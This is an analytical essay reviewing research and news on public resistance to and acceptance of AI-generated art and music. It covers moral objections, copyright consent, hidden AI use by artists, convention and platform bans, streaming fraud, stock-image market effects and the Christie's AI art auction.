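In *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) gives an explanation that depends less on threat. She argues that viewers judge a work partly by imagining how someone made it, including the effort and the moment of insight. They cannot do this with an AI picture, so they may admire it but find nobody to credit. She expects some people to be angry because AI breaks their expectations about authorship, and others to be uneasy.

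This would explain why perceived effort and authenticity matched the penalty for AI writing so well. However, Dolese reports no new data, and one of her predictions already looks doubtful. She expects people to accept AI more readily when they think of it as an artist's tool, but describing it that way did not help in the writing experiments, though the description was vague.

Belief in unique human creativity is a good predictor of who will object, but researchers have not proven that it causes the objection. To test whether it does, they would have to change the belief. They could give some people persuasive evidence that machines can be creative, give others an unrelated text, and then compare the label effect in the two groups.

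### Learning how image generators work

Researchers have tested the moral explanation by changing what people knew. Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology and neuroscience of art at ETH Zurich, ran three experiments with 100 people each and described them in Scientific American.

In the first, all participants saw 20 landscapes and 20 portraits that the image generator DALL-E 3 had made in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of them also read a short explanation of how an algorithm learns from a large set of art images and descriptions, such as the artist's name, and then generates new images from written prompts. Participants rated how acceptable it was to make such art with AI, to earn money or prestige from it and to call it conventional art.

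People who had read the explanation found the images less morally acceptable, especially when someone gained money or acclaim from them. Bara assigned the explanation at random, so either it or chance caused the difference. The evidence for job fears and identity threat as causes is weaker, because researchers mostly measured feelings that people already had.

In her second experiment, Bara mentioned that some of the pictures had been exhibited, sold or praised, but this did not make them more acceptable to people who knew how the generator worked. If this holds more widely, auction records and gallery shows may do little to persuade people with moral objections.

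The third experiment tested automatic reactions in people who had received no explanation. They saw Impressionist pictures and had to respond quickly when labels such as "AI art" and "good" matched what was on the screen. People who automatically associate AI art with badness should find some of these pairings easier than others. Bara found no reliable difference between AI and human art and concludes that people learn their moral resistance over time.

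That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The first experiment showed an immediate response to a short text, and nobody followed the participants to see whether it lasted. People could also have held a considered objection for years without forming an automatic association.

Two accounts of the research disagree about whether the explanation also affected how much people liked the images. Bara writes in Scientific American that the images' aesthetic appeal did not change. The abstract of the preprint, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, reports that both moral acceptability and aesthetic appeal fell in contexts such as financial gain and artistic status. Moral objection explains why people disapprove of AI art, but it could help explain why a label lowers their enjoyment only if appeal fell.

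Even an unchanged average would not rule out a small effect. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one as small as Raj and colleagues found for writing.

The results also suggest that familiarity may increase or reduce acceptance, depending on whether people have used an image generator or learned how companies build one. Artists in Lovato and colleagues' survey who had used AI saw it as less of a threat, while Bara's participants grew more critical after reading a few sentences about how AI is trained.

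### Consent and copying

In early 2025, Christie's in New York sold a collection of AI art for more than $700,000, above its estimate. More than 6,000 artists protested that the models behind the works had been trained on copyrighted images without their creators' consent, a complaint about AI training that RJ Palmer had made in 2022. Christie's argued that the works demonstrated human agency.

Defenders of AI training point out that human artists also learn from pictures they never paid for. Critics reply that no art student can produce thousands of pictures in another artist's style in an afternoon. The reply has force, but it is about competition rather than permission. A company could get every artist's consent and still put many of them out of work, and a free model trained on unlicensed pictures could wrong artists without reducing their sales.

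Artists themselves distinguish these issues. In Lovato and colleagues' 2023 survey, 80% wanted companies to disclose in detail which images they had used for training, well above the 62% who saw a threat to art workers. The survey also asked what artists would consider fair compensation for the use of their work:

| Preferred arrangement | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| No payment needed, but for-profit companies should not profit | 23% |
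| No payment needed, but nobody else should profit | 6% |
| Would donate the work | 18% |
| No need to profit | 5% |
| A flat fee or a share of profits | 37% |
| Not comfortable with any of the options | 9% |
| A tax, or another arrangement | 3% |

Lovato and colleagues describe the half of artists who needed no payment as caring about who profits. The table suggests a smaller group, since only 29% chose an answer that objected to someone else's profit, and the others asked for nothing. Still, more artists wanted to deny companies a profit than wanted a flat fee (12%), and payment might not resolve the first group's objection.

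The artists were more divided about AI copying their style than about secrecy over training. When Lovato and colleagues asked who should own an AI work in the respondent's recognisable style, 41% agreed that it should belong to the artist, 39% to the person who used the AI and 27% to the company that built the model. Respondents could agree with more than one of these.

Bara's explanation mentioned training on art images but not whether the artists had agreed or been paid. Her participants may have inferred that the company had taken the pictures without asking, or they may have objected to someone earning money and prestige by typing a prompt. To separate the two, researchers could tell one group that the artists had licensed their work and another that they had not, while describing the prompting identically to both. If people mainly object to the lack of permission, they should object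 less to songs from licensed models such as Suno's newest ones. Licences will make little difference if people mainly mind how little the person typing the prompt contributes.

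## How social norms form around AI art

Private dislike of AI art becomes a social norm when people learn that others share it and begin to expect disapproval of anyone who uses AI. An illustrator who expects disapproval can avoid AI or use it secretly. Either way, colleagues see less AI use than they otherwise would, so the norm looks stronger to the next person deciding whether to use it. There is good evidence that people who admit to using AI lose standing, and weaker evidence that public protest changes the minds of those who see it. In some workplaces the pressure is to use AI, and artists who dislike it use it anyway because their colleagues do.

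### Seeing other people object

Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, tested whether seeing a single tweet about image generators changes people's opinions. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,035 US adults, using quotas to match the population in gender, age, race, education, income and region. They showed about four-fifths of them one of four real tweets, chosen at random, and showed the rest none. Everyone then said whether they supported the development of image generators, whether AI images could be real art and whether such images should compete against human art. The researchers averaged the answers into an index of support from 0 to 4:

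| Tweet | Sender | Support compared with no tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI art "is real art" | Suhail Doshi, founder of Playground AI | +0.23 |
| An artist is "extremely concerned" | RJ Palmer, digital artist | −0.28 |
| Artists are furious that AI trained on their work | CNN | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Both sides of the Colorado prize dispute | The New York Times | −0.08 (not significant) |

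The two significant effects are each about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the average penalty for AI writing. If people were mainly following the crowd, CNN's report of a whole group's anger should have influenced them more than one artist's worry. It did not, although the difference between the two tweets could be due to chance. Palmer also told readers that AI could make art that looked fully human and attached four examples, so readers may have reacted to that news instead of to his disapproval.

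None of the tweets significantly changed how strongly people believed that image generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles, compared with seeing no tweet. Palmer's readers did hold these beliefs more strongly than Doshi's, by 0.32 points. (The paper's text states this difference the wrong way round, but the direction is clear from its regression table.)

Many respondents already had a view about where AI art should be allowed. Half opposed letting AI images compete against human art, while only 24% denied that AI images could be real art. So at least 26% opposed the competition without denying that the images could be art.

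Brewer and colleagues measured opinions right after people saw a tweet, so the effects may have faded within days. Repeated exposure could strengthen them, but people who encounter both sides may hardly change their minds, as the result for the New York Times tweet suggests. The survey was also done when image generators were new to most people, so one more tweet would probably have less influence now.

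On social media, people see other viewers' reactions along with the work. *AI vs. Human Paintings?* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared 207 TikTok slideshows of AI paintings with 210 of human paintings, all collected in November 2023. TikTok required creators to label AI content. A language model scored each comment as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and the average was 0.30 for AI paintings and 0.53 for human ones. Comments on AI paintings were less favourable, but still more often positive than negative.

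The averages and standard deviations imply that about 33% of the comments on AI paintings were negative, compared with 22% of those on human paintings. However, the paper also reports that 19,071 of the 42,199 comments on AI paintings were negative. That is 45%, which is impossible if the average was 0.30. The complaints included perceived theft, disappointed expectations and the pictures' hyperrealistic look.

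Viewers liked human paintings almost twice as often per view, but they shared AI paintings nearly three times as often. Sharing could express amazement or mockery. The pictures' aesthetic quality, as scored automatically, did not significantly affect the gap in engagement.

Wang and colleagues discarded comments that had received no likes, so at least one other user had endorsed each remaining comment. This makes the comments better evidence of shared opinion, but less representative of what viewers thought. The two kinds of slideshow may also have attracted different audiences, and a painter's followers are likely to be kind. The researchers also did not test whether reading hostile comments changed anyone's opinion.

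Research on organised protest uses an even narrower sample. A project described by snurb.info gathered tweets from anti-AI-art hashtags and mapped the discussion from retweet patterns. This is a sensible way to find influential opponents, but most people who post under such hashtags have already taken a side.

### Why people hide their use of AI

People may think less of an artist for using AI even when they think no less of the work. McGuire reports three experiments and a field survey in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*. People's ratings of creative work did not reliably differ between creators who had worked with AI and those who had worked with another person. But people judged the creators who had worked with AI more negatively and thought those creators had put in less effort.

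Disclosing AI use can damage even an established artist's reputation. Carnevale, Benegal and Vincent played people a short piece of music and credited it either to the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer or to a first-year music student. Telling some listeners that the composer had made it "in collaboration with AI technology" damaged both composers' reputations, according to FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*. Listeners did assume that Zimmer had relied on AI less than the student had, so his fame protected his share of the credit.

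The same team's second experiment involved an advertising employee with a strong creative record, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Confess and Pay* (2026). The employee either admitted using AI for creative work, claimed to use it only for administration, denied using it or did not mention it. Admitting creative use damaged the employee's reputation, and denying any use helped no more than not mentioning it. An artist who uses no AI may therefore gain little by saying so, at least when nobody has asked.

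Hiding AI use is risky. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, trust in a graphic designer fell by 20% when the designer disclosed using AI, and fell more when someone else exposed it (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). SmarterArticles concludes that disclosure rules lead people to hide their AI use, but whether they benefit from hiding it depends on how likely they are to get caught.

Suppose admitting AI use costs an illustrator 20 points of a client's trust, and being exposed costs 40. If the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding costs 40*p* points on average. Hiding is then cheaper than admitting as long as:

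40*p* < 20, so *p* < 0.5

As AI images become harder to recognise, artists are less likely to be caught using AI and more tempted to conceal it. Clients who ask for early sketches or layered files make detection more likely.

A poll published on 30 July 2026 suggests that many people would hide their use of AI in their work generally. Use.AI, a company that sells access to several AI models through one interface, surveyed 7,200 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Latin America. According to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, 46% would not reveal AI's role in work under their own name, while 54% thought other people should disclose it.

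These figures do not establish the double standard that TechRadar's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* describes. Because 46% and 54% add up to 100%, everyone who would hide AI use might also think that others need not disclose it. To measure a double standard, Use.AI would have to report how many people would hide their own AI use but think others should disclose theirs.

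The poll has other weaknesses. Use.AI benefits if AI use seems normal, it published neither its sampling method nor a margin of error, and it asked about work in general, not art. The answers on authorship suggest that fear is not the only reason people stay silent about using AI. In the poll, 69% considered AI output their own if they had supplied the instructions and approved the final version, so they may not think they have anything to disclose.

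Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required companies to label AI content that could pass for authentic, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Jussupow et al. point out in *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* that researchers have mostly studied how such labels affect audiences and have paid little attention to creators. An artist who expects a label might do more of the work by hand to justify signing it, or might put in less effort because the label will lower the work's reputation anyway.

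### When colleagues push artists towards AI

Peer pressure can also spread the use of AI among people who object to it. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, followed a group of Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025. They recruited 17 people through social media, of whom 11 were professionals and six were hobbyists. Each year the painters answered a questionnaire and gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes. By 2025, 13 remained. Their average agreement with two of the statements, on a scale from 0 to 10, was:

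| Statement | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am positive about using generative AI in creative work | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

In 2021 several painters treated image generators as toys, but they turned against the generators in 2022, when AI pictures filled the sites where they posted their own work. Words such as "ugly" and "trash" appeared 155 times in the 2022 interviews, 34 times in 2023 and hardly ever in 2024.

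Social pressure began while attitudes were at their lowest. In 2022, one painter's colleagues kept posting AI drafts in a group chat, and he felt out of touch if he ignored them. Another painter did not trust the software but feared being left behind. In 2023, a third painter said people who had laughed at AI drawings now posted them casually. By 2024, clients were asking why a painter had not used AI for concept sketches. The painter from the group chat said, "Even if I don't like AI art, I have no choice."

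Meng and colleagues call this "reluctant adoption". The painters learned a descriptive norm, that everyone around them used AI, before they accepted that artists ought to use it. Those who depended on clients and employers had the most reason to comply. Among eight painters who stayed either professionals or hobbyists throughout, the professionals' attitudes averaged close to 8 in 2025 and the hobbyists' about 6.

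The group became divided in 2025. Some painters withdrew from circles that used a lot of AI, while others defended it as a professional tool. One woman had friends who insisted that real artists must reject AI completely and others who posted AI drafts every day, and their conversations sometimes turned into arguments. Several painters developed personal rules. One always drew part of the picture herself, such as a character's face, because she felt that part expressed her identity. Another sketched by hand, let AI add the colour and then corrected the result.

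The painters still had objections after they adopted AI. Their concern about copyright grew even as their attitude to AI improved, and some complained that the time they saved benefited only their employers. One painter used to take a week to make a game concept drawing and could now make three in a day, for almost the same salary.

Peer pressure was probably not the only cause of the change. Image generators improved greatly in the same years, and several painters said they had come to like the pictures. The painters who left the study may also have been the most hostile, which would make the later averages too high. But even if all of them would have scored 0 in 2025, the original group's average would still have been about 6, far above the 1.2 of 2022.

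The paper's records are not entirely reliable. The averages for 2024 and 2025 are possible with 14 respondents but not with the stated 13, and the text includes a 2025 quote from a painter who, according to the participant table, left after 2022. These errors are too small to have produced the rise in attitudes, but the study describes the experience of one group, which is too small to establish how Chinese painters in general feel.

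### From complaints to written rules

American comic artists have used peer pressure to keep AI out. San Diego Comic-Con, the largest American comics convention, used to accept AI pictures in its art show. According to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*, exhibitors had to mark them as AI-produced, could not sell them and had to disclose if they had asked for a picture in the style of something else. The policy attracted little attention at first, as the title of Bleeding Cool's *After Two Years Of No-One Noticing, SDCC Changes Its A.I. Art Policy* suggests.

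In January 2026 the comic artist Tiana Oreglia noticed the AI policy for San Diego Comic-Con's art show, alerted her friends and wrote to the convention. Karla Ortiz, an artist with a large online following, publicly called the policy a disgrace that rewarded and normalised exploitation. Within 24 hours Comic-Con had banned material created by AI "either partially or wholly". Graphic Policy's *San Diego Comic-Con Quietly Updates its Art Show AI Policy Reversing Course* (2026) published the new wording on 14 January.

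Oreglia told 404 Media that the art show's organiser, Glen Wooten, had explained to her that the ban on sales was meant to discourage people from submitting AI pictures. She said Wooten seemed to oppose generative AI himself, but could not get the policy changed until artists complained loudly. Comic-Con did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, the protest gave the convention a reason to act on an objection Wooten already held, and a fairly small number of artists was enough because they did not need to persuade him.

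The new rule also covers AI-assisted work. It would exclude the Chinese painter who draws by hand and uses AI only for colour, if the art show's coordinator found out. The coordinator decides doubtful cases. Animation Magazine's *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show* (2026) reports that GalaxyCon, Dragon Con and Emerald City Comic Con had already acted against AI art. At Dragon Con in September 2025, organisers called the police to escort out a vendor of AI art. Oreglia nevertheless saw more AI art at conventions than before, including in the dealers' hall of one that, as far as she knew, had no ban.

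On 13 January 2026 Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell their work directly to fans, banned music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI". It also banned the use of AI to impersonate other artists or styles. CDM described Bandcamp as the first major platform with a strict prohibition. Bandcamp said it wanted fans to be confident that humans had made the music they found there.

The words "in substantial part" allow more AI-assisted work than Comic-Con's rule does, but they do not specify how much assistance is too much. Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026) pointed out that musicians may use AI to clean up a recording or suggest chords.

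Bandcamp asks users to report suspicious music and reserves the right to remove it "on suspicion of being AI generated", according to guidelines reproduced by 5 Mag. This could harm human musicians, because listeners often cannot identify AI songs. If AI made 50 of 1,000 songs and listeners classified two-thirds of each kind correctly, they would suspect about 33 AI songs and 317 human ones, so fewer than one in ten suspected songs would be AI-made. Bandcamp's results should be better, since people are more likely to report songs they feel sure about and its staff review the reports, although staff who judge by listening face the same difficulty.

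Award bodies can also punish AI use by withdrawing prizes they have already given. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its studio, Sandfall Interactive, had used generative AI during development. The studio said the AI images were placeholders that it had replaced soon after release. The organisers enforced a rule about how the game was made, even though most of what players saw was human-made.

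Other institutions, such as Warner Music and the Belfast gallery, have become more accepting, but a clear case of an arts organisation lifting an outright ban is harder to find. It is also too early to know whether organisers will keep enforcing most of these bans once more of their exhibitors use AI.

### Identical designs in copyright disputes

Attitudes to AI can influence how people apply rules that do not mention it. In a set of experiments on copyright disputes, participants read about a company whose new designs arguably infringed an existing copyright. All participants saw the same designs, but some read that the company had hired a human designer and others that it had used a generative AI art system. Those who thought AI had made the designs were more likely to recommend a lawsuit, to find the designs substantially similar to the original and to rule that the company had infringed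 the copyright.

Judging similarity means comparing two works, so who made them should not matter. The maker's identity is more relevant to whether one work was copied from the other. Two designers can make similar pictures independently, but people may assume that an AI system was trained on the original. This suspicion may have influenced participants' comparisons. They may also have wanted to punish the company for not paying a designer.

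The researchers conclude that companies face a greater legal risk when they use AI, though they do not argue that the bias is unjust. The risk might be lower or higher in a real trial, because jurors hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case before reaching a verdict.

People may judge AI work harshly even when they think its user contributes something. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) describes an art competition with rewards, in which some participants made pictures with AI and others evaluated them. The 432 participants believed that making AI art takes creativity and effort, but not skill.

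### Do people overestimate how much others object?

People sometimes follow a norm that few of them privately support, because each believes the others support it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. No study appears to have measured whether people overestimate how much others object to AI art. Researchers would need to ask people whether they object and what share of others they think object, then compare the average estimate with the actual share. They could then tell a random half of the participants the actual share and see whether more people in that half were willing to admit to using AI.

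People who judge public opinion by online protests may overestimate opposition to AI art. Those who feel strongly are more likely to post about it, while the many Americans in Pew's poll whose view of a painting would not change on learning that AI made it have little reason to comment.

Research on workplaces suggests that fear of disapproval for using AI is at least partly justified. In four experiments with 4,439 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people who use AI tools expect others to see them as lazier and less competent. Observers did judge them that way, according to SmarterArticles. Managers who rarely used AI penalised job candidates who did, but evaluators who often used it themselves did not. If the art world works the same way, artists who use AI may have reason to expect criticism only from colleagues who avoid it.

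People underestimate how many others use AI, at least for writing messages. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) estimated on average that 42% of Americans used chatbots for this, which was too low. They thought their own friends, relatives and close colleagues were even less likely to use them this way.

A similar mistake among artists could keep a norm in place after most of them have stopped following it. In an online group of 100 illustrators, for example, 60 might secretly use AI. If each of the 60 would admit it only after at least ten others had, none would. The group would appear to be free of AI, and a newcomer would reasonably conclude that its members disapprove of it. If an employer's disclosure rule then forced ten of the 60 to reveal their AI use, the other 50 would follow, and the apparent consensus would disappear even though nobody had changed their mind about AI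 art.

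## What people stream, buy and sell

Some artists hide their use of AI, so some people pay for AI art unknowingly. A stream or sale is evidence of acceptance only if the person chose the work and knew that AI had made it. Figures for AI music seldom meet both conditions. The clearest evidence of acceptance comes from a stock-image site that required sellers to label AI images. Customers still bought them, and sales of images made without AI fell by about 30%.

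### Uploads, streams and fraud

The French streaming service Deezer uses software to detect songs made wholly by generators such as Suno. In October 2026 it received nearly 90,000 of these songs a day, and they made up more than half of all new music on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). But they accounted for 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

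In streaming fraud, someone uploads songs and has automated accounts play them to collect royalties. If AI songs receive 2% of all streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, the share that comes from real listening is:

2% × (1 − 0.85) = 0.3%

The true share could be higher, since 85% is the top of Deezer's range and dates from 2025.

The gap between uploads and listening has several causes. One person can generate hundreds of songs in a day, and each counts as one upload, the same as a song that a band spent weeks recording. New songs also compete for listeners with everything musicians have already released. Fraud adds to the uploads because a few hundred plays of each of several thousand songs may look less suspicious than a million plays of one unknown song. Many AI songs have no audience. In July 2026 Deezer began deleting AI songs that nobody had played for six months, along with those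 used for fraud, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

Deezer excludes AI songs from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, which reduces how often people stream them. Their small share of streams is therefore poor evidence that listeners dislike AI music, and the share could be larger on services that recommend it. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a reason to present AI music as a problem.

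Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that removes AI songs from search results, which may provide a better measure of resistance. In an Ipsos survey for Deezer, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Use of the switch will show how many people care enough to act, although many users never change their settings.

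### Songs people don't know they have

In the same survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer compared this with the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October 2026, and found that nearly 57% of these people had at least one AI song. If the people in the survey had similar playlists, at least about 31% of them (74 + 57 − 100) had an AI song while believing they had none.

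The two groups may differ, however, and a single song is a low threshold. Even rare detection errors could matter. Suppose the software wrongly flags one human song in 1,000. The chance that it flags at least one song for somebody who has saved 500 songs, all of them human, is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With one error in 10,000 songs, the chance falls to about 5%. The 57% figure is therefore reliable only if the software almost never mistakes a human song for an AI one.

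Even if every detection is correct, saving a song unknowingly doesn't show that a listener accepts AI music. In the survey, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated songs. Some would presumably keep a favourite after learning that it was AI-generated, and others would delete it. Deezer labels AI music, so it could count how many new subscribers remove those songs once they see the label.

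### Three AI acts

The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated rock band, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025. Its Spotify page presented it as an ordinary band until that month, when the description was changed to call it a synthetic music project. Spotify counts anyone who plays a song once in 28 days as a monthly listener, so the total could include people who heard one song in a playlist and never noticed the band's name.

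Xania Monet's listeners had more chance to learn that AI was involved. According to Alvarado's *Xania Monet*, Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and basic compositions herself and uses Suno for the vocals. The songs therefore fall somewhere between AI art and AI-assisted work. In autumn 2025, "How Was I Supposed to Know" reached No. 30 on Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart, making Monet the first AI artist known to have entered a Billboard radio chart.

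A radio chart mainly reflects what station programmers choose, and a song doesn't need many stations to enter this one. AllHipHop's *AI Artist Xania Monet Makes Billboard History* reported that 15 of the stations that count towards it had played the song. Barrett Media's *Xania Monet the first AI artist just cracked radio* (2025) put the total at about 25 stations and reported 44.4 million streams and just over $52,000 in royalties. The streams are better evidence of an audience than the radio chart, though they do not show how many listeners knew about the AI. According to Respers France's *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut on a Billboard*, Hallwood Media signed the act to a multimillion-dollar deal after what Billboard called a bidding war, so several companies evidently expected the audience to last.

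Breaking Rust, an AI-generated country singer, caused more alarm in November 2025, when "Walk My Walk" reached No. 1 on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. Another AI act, Cain Walker, was at No. 3. The chart counts only paid downloads from shops such as iTunes, and few people still buy music that way. Backstage Country's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* (2025) reported estimates of around 3,000 sales. Axios' *America's most-downloaded country artist?* (2025) nevertheless took the chart positions as proof that real people loved the songs.

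Sales of other songs put that number in proportion. The first two rows below come from Billboard's *Country Update* (2024) and the last from Michigan Public (2026):

| Song | When | Downloads in a week | Chart position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim McGraw, "Live Like You Were Dying" | January 2024 | 3,000 | No. 3, Country Digital Song Sales |
| Zach Bryan, "I Remember Everything" | January 2024 | 4,000 | No. 1, Hot Country Songs |
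| Breaking Rust, "Walk My Walk" | November 2025 | About 3,000 | No. 1, Country Digital Song Sales |
| Ella Langley, "Choosin' Texas" | March 2026 | About 6,000 | No. 1, Hot 100 |

The charts that rank Bryan and Langley also count streams and radio plays. Bryan's song had 21.5 million American streams in the week it sold 4,000 copies. "Walk My Walk" had about 2.5 million Spotify streams in total around the time it topped the sales chart, according to Taste of Country. It did not appear on Spotify's or Apple Music's daily country streaming charts, according to The Week's *The most downloaded country song in the US is AI-generated*. Still, Breaking Rust had nearly 2 million monthly listeners on Spotify, a substantial audience for an unknown singer.

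Sales of McGraw's 20-year-old song rose by 1,547% in a week, from about 180 copies to about 3,000, partly because iTunes was selling it for 69 cents. At that price, 3,000 copies cost $2,070, so a few enthusiasts or one person with a modest budget could lift a song into the top three. Saving Country Music's *From Bad to Catastrophic* (2025) alleged that fraud was very likely behind the AI songs' sales. The site wanted Billboard to remove the songs from the chart, so its accusation needs independent evidence.

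Fans of Breaking Rust differed in how much they knew about the singer. Newswav's *The most downloaded country song in the US right now was made* quoted a YouTube user who liked the song "no matter who created it" and an Instagram user who could not tell whether the singer was real. Others asked the singer to tour Australia or play in London. All of them liked the music, but only the YouTube user had clearly decided that its origin didn't matter.

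### A marketplace that admitted AI images

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large stock-image site whose customers could see which images involved AI. The site sells subscriptions to businesses, bloggers and journalists who need pictures for brochures and articles. It announced in December 2022 that it would admit AI images and began doing so about six months later. Sellers had to label any image made even partly with AI, and the site suspended sellers it caught lying. Every image cost the same, so AI images had no price advantage.

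The site continued to ban AI from pictures of real brands, such as Starbucks and Tesla, mainly for copyright reasons. This allowed Goldberg and Lam to compare 1,445 search terms that were open to AI with 395 brand names that were not. Suppose monthly sales of "tennis ball" pictures rose from 100 to 150, while sales of "Starbucks" pictures rose from 100 to 110. The brand pictures show roughly what would have happened without AI, so the estimated effect of AI on tennis-ball sales is:

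(150 / 100) / (110 / 100) − 1 ≈ 36%

The method assumes that both kinds of picture would otherwise have followed the same trend, which they had roughly done before the announcement. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, later published new estimates from the same site:

| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
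| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold that involved no AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 column converts the paper's logarithmic results into percentages. Goldberg and Lam's introduction presents them as percentages without converting them, which gives smaller increases of 78% for new images and 39% for sales. Stanford's *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) repeats both figures. The two sets of estimates differ on how much the market grew, but in both, sales of images made without AI fell by about 30%.

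That fall was partly because artists added fewer pictures. But the share of new non-AI pictures that sold also fell, by 5.6 percentage points in the 2025 estimates, which suggests that some customers switched to AI images. The average quality of new non-AI pictures, measured by a model trained on earlier sales, rose slightly, so the artists who stopped were probably the less successful ones. Those who stayed moved into more specialised subjects.

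In the six months after the announcement, before the site began admitting AI images, the number of new pictures made without AI fell by about 14% and the number of artists making them fell by about 16%. Customers switching to AI images therefore cannot explain the decline. Some artists may have expected to lose sales, while others may have left in protest.

Human sellers had some protection in markets that mainly featured pictures of people, where output without AI fell by about 17%, compared with 23% in other markets. The site requires a signed release for anyone recognisable in a picture. A photographer can get one from a hired model, but it is harder to get one for an AI-generated face that happens to resemble somebody.

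This study is the strongest behavioural evidence against a general refusal to buy AI work. Customers could see the label and filter out AI images. But a journalist who needs a picture of a petrol pump has little reason to care whether it expresses anyone's feelings, and readers who later see it in an article may not learn that AI made it. The label also covered AI-assisted work, so some images may have been photographs with small AI edits.

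### Attention to fan art

Authenticity may matter more on Pixiv, a Japanese site where people follow individual artists who draw anime and manga pictures. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examined what happened there after NovelAI released an anime image generator in October 2022. A month later, AI had made about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics, because it could not easily keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. The study therefore compared illustrators with comic artists, excluding the few who had adopted AI as a main tool.

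After the release, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among artists who linked to sites where they sold subscriptions or other work. Each illustration also received fewer bookmarks, which matters because artists try to turn attention into paid subscriptions. Uploads fell most among artists who drew characters popular with AI users.

Pictures can get fewer bookmarks even if viewers don't prefer AI pictures. If people bookmark ten pictures a week and the site adds more, each picture will get fewer bookmarks on average. Either way, Pixiv's human artists lost attention. Fewer than 0.5% of existing artists took up AI, so newcomers must have made most of the AI pictures.

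*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied a Chinese site where clients commission pictures. After an anime image generator leaked online, prices fell, but human creators received more orders and more revenue. The later results from Pixiv and the stock-image site are less encouraging, but the markets differ. A client who commissions a picture still needs somebody to interpret the request, and an artist can use AI to do that job more cheaply. On a stock-image site, the finished AI picture competes directly with the artist's own.

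### The Christie's auction

Bidders at an auction of AI art know what they are buying. Christie's held its first sale devoted entirely to such art, *Augmented Intelligence* (2025), online from 20 February to 5 March 2025. It sold 28 of the 34 lots for $728,784 including fees, as Brady (2025), in *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000*, reported. The headline compared that total with an estimate of $600,000, but the estimate left out the fees that buyers pay on top of their bids. The individual prices fit a fee of 26%, which means that the bids themselves came to:

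$728,784 / 1.26 = $578,400

HENI's *Refik Anadol Leads Christie's Online $728,800 'Augmented Intelligence' Auction* (2025) concluded that the sale had fallen short because its total was below the lots' combined low estimates of $806,100. Fourteen lots either drew no acceptable bid or sold for less than their low estimate, according to AFP's *Christie's first AI art auction sees hits... and plenty of misses* (2025). Refik Anadol's moving picture made from images of Earth and space brought in $277,200, or 38% of the total. The lot with the highest estimate, Pindar Van Arman's *Emerging Faces*, did not sell.

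This was a small sale by Christie's standards. On the day it ended, two Christie's evening sales in London raised more than £130 million. Christie's may have valued the AI sale mainly for attracting new customers, since 37% of the registered bidders had never dealt with the house before and 48% were millennials or younger.

Artists published an open letter against Christie's AI art auction the day after the auction house announced it. The letter had 3,576 signatures within two days (Porterfield, 2025, *Thousands call on Christie's to cancel AI art auction in open letter*) and almost 6,500 by the end of the sale. It complained that AI models were trained on unlicensed work. Christie's replied that the artists in the sale had established careers and used AI to enhance their work. One of those artists, Sarp Kerem Yavuz, argued that an AI image draws on millions of pictures, so no single artist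 can claim it.

Karla Ortiz, who later helped overturn Comic-Con's policy on AI art, was among the first to sign, according to Michigan Public (2025). Comic-Con gave way to artists within a day, but Christie's went ahead. A comics convention depends on artists to exhibit and attract visitors, while an auction house needs only a few bidders for each lot. Expensive AI art can therefore sell even when artists widely disapprove of it.

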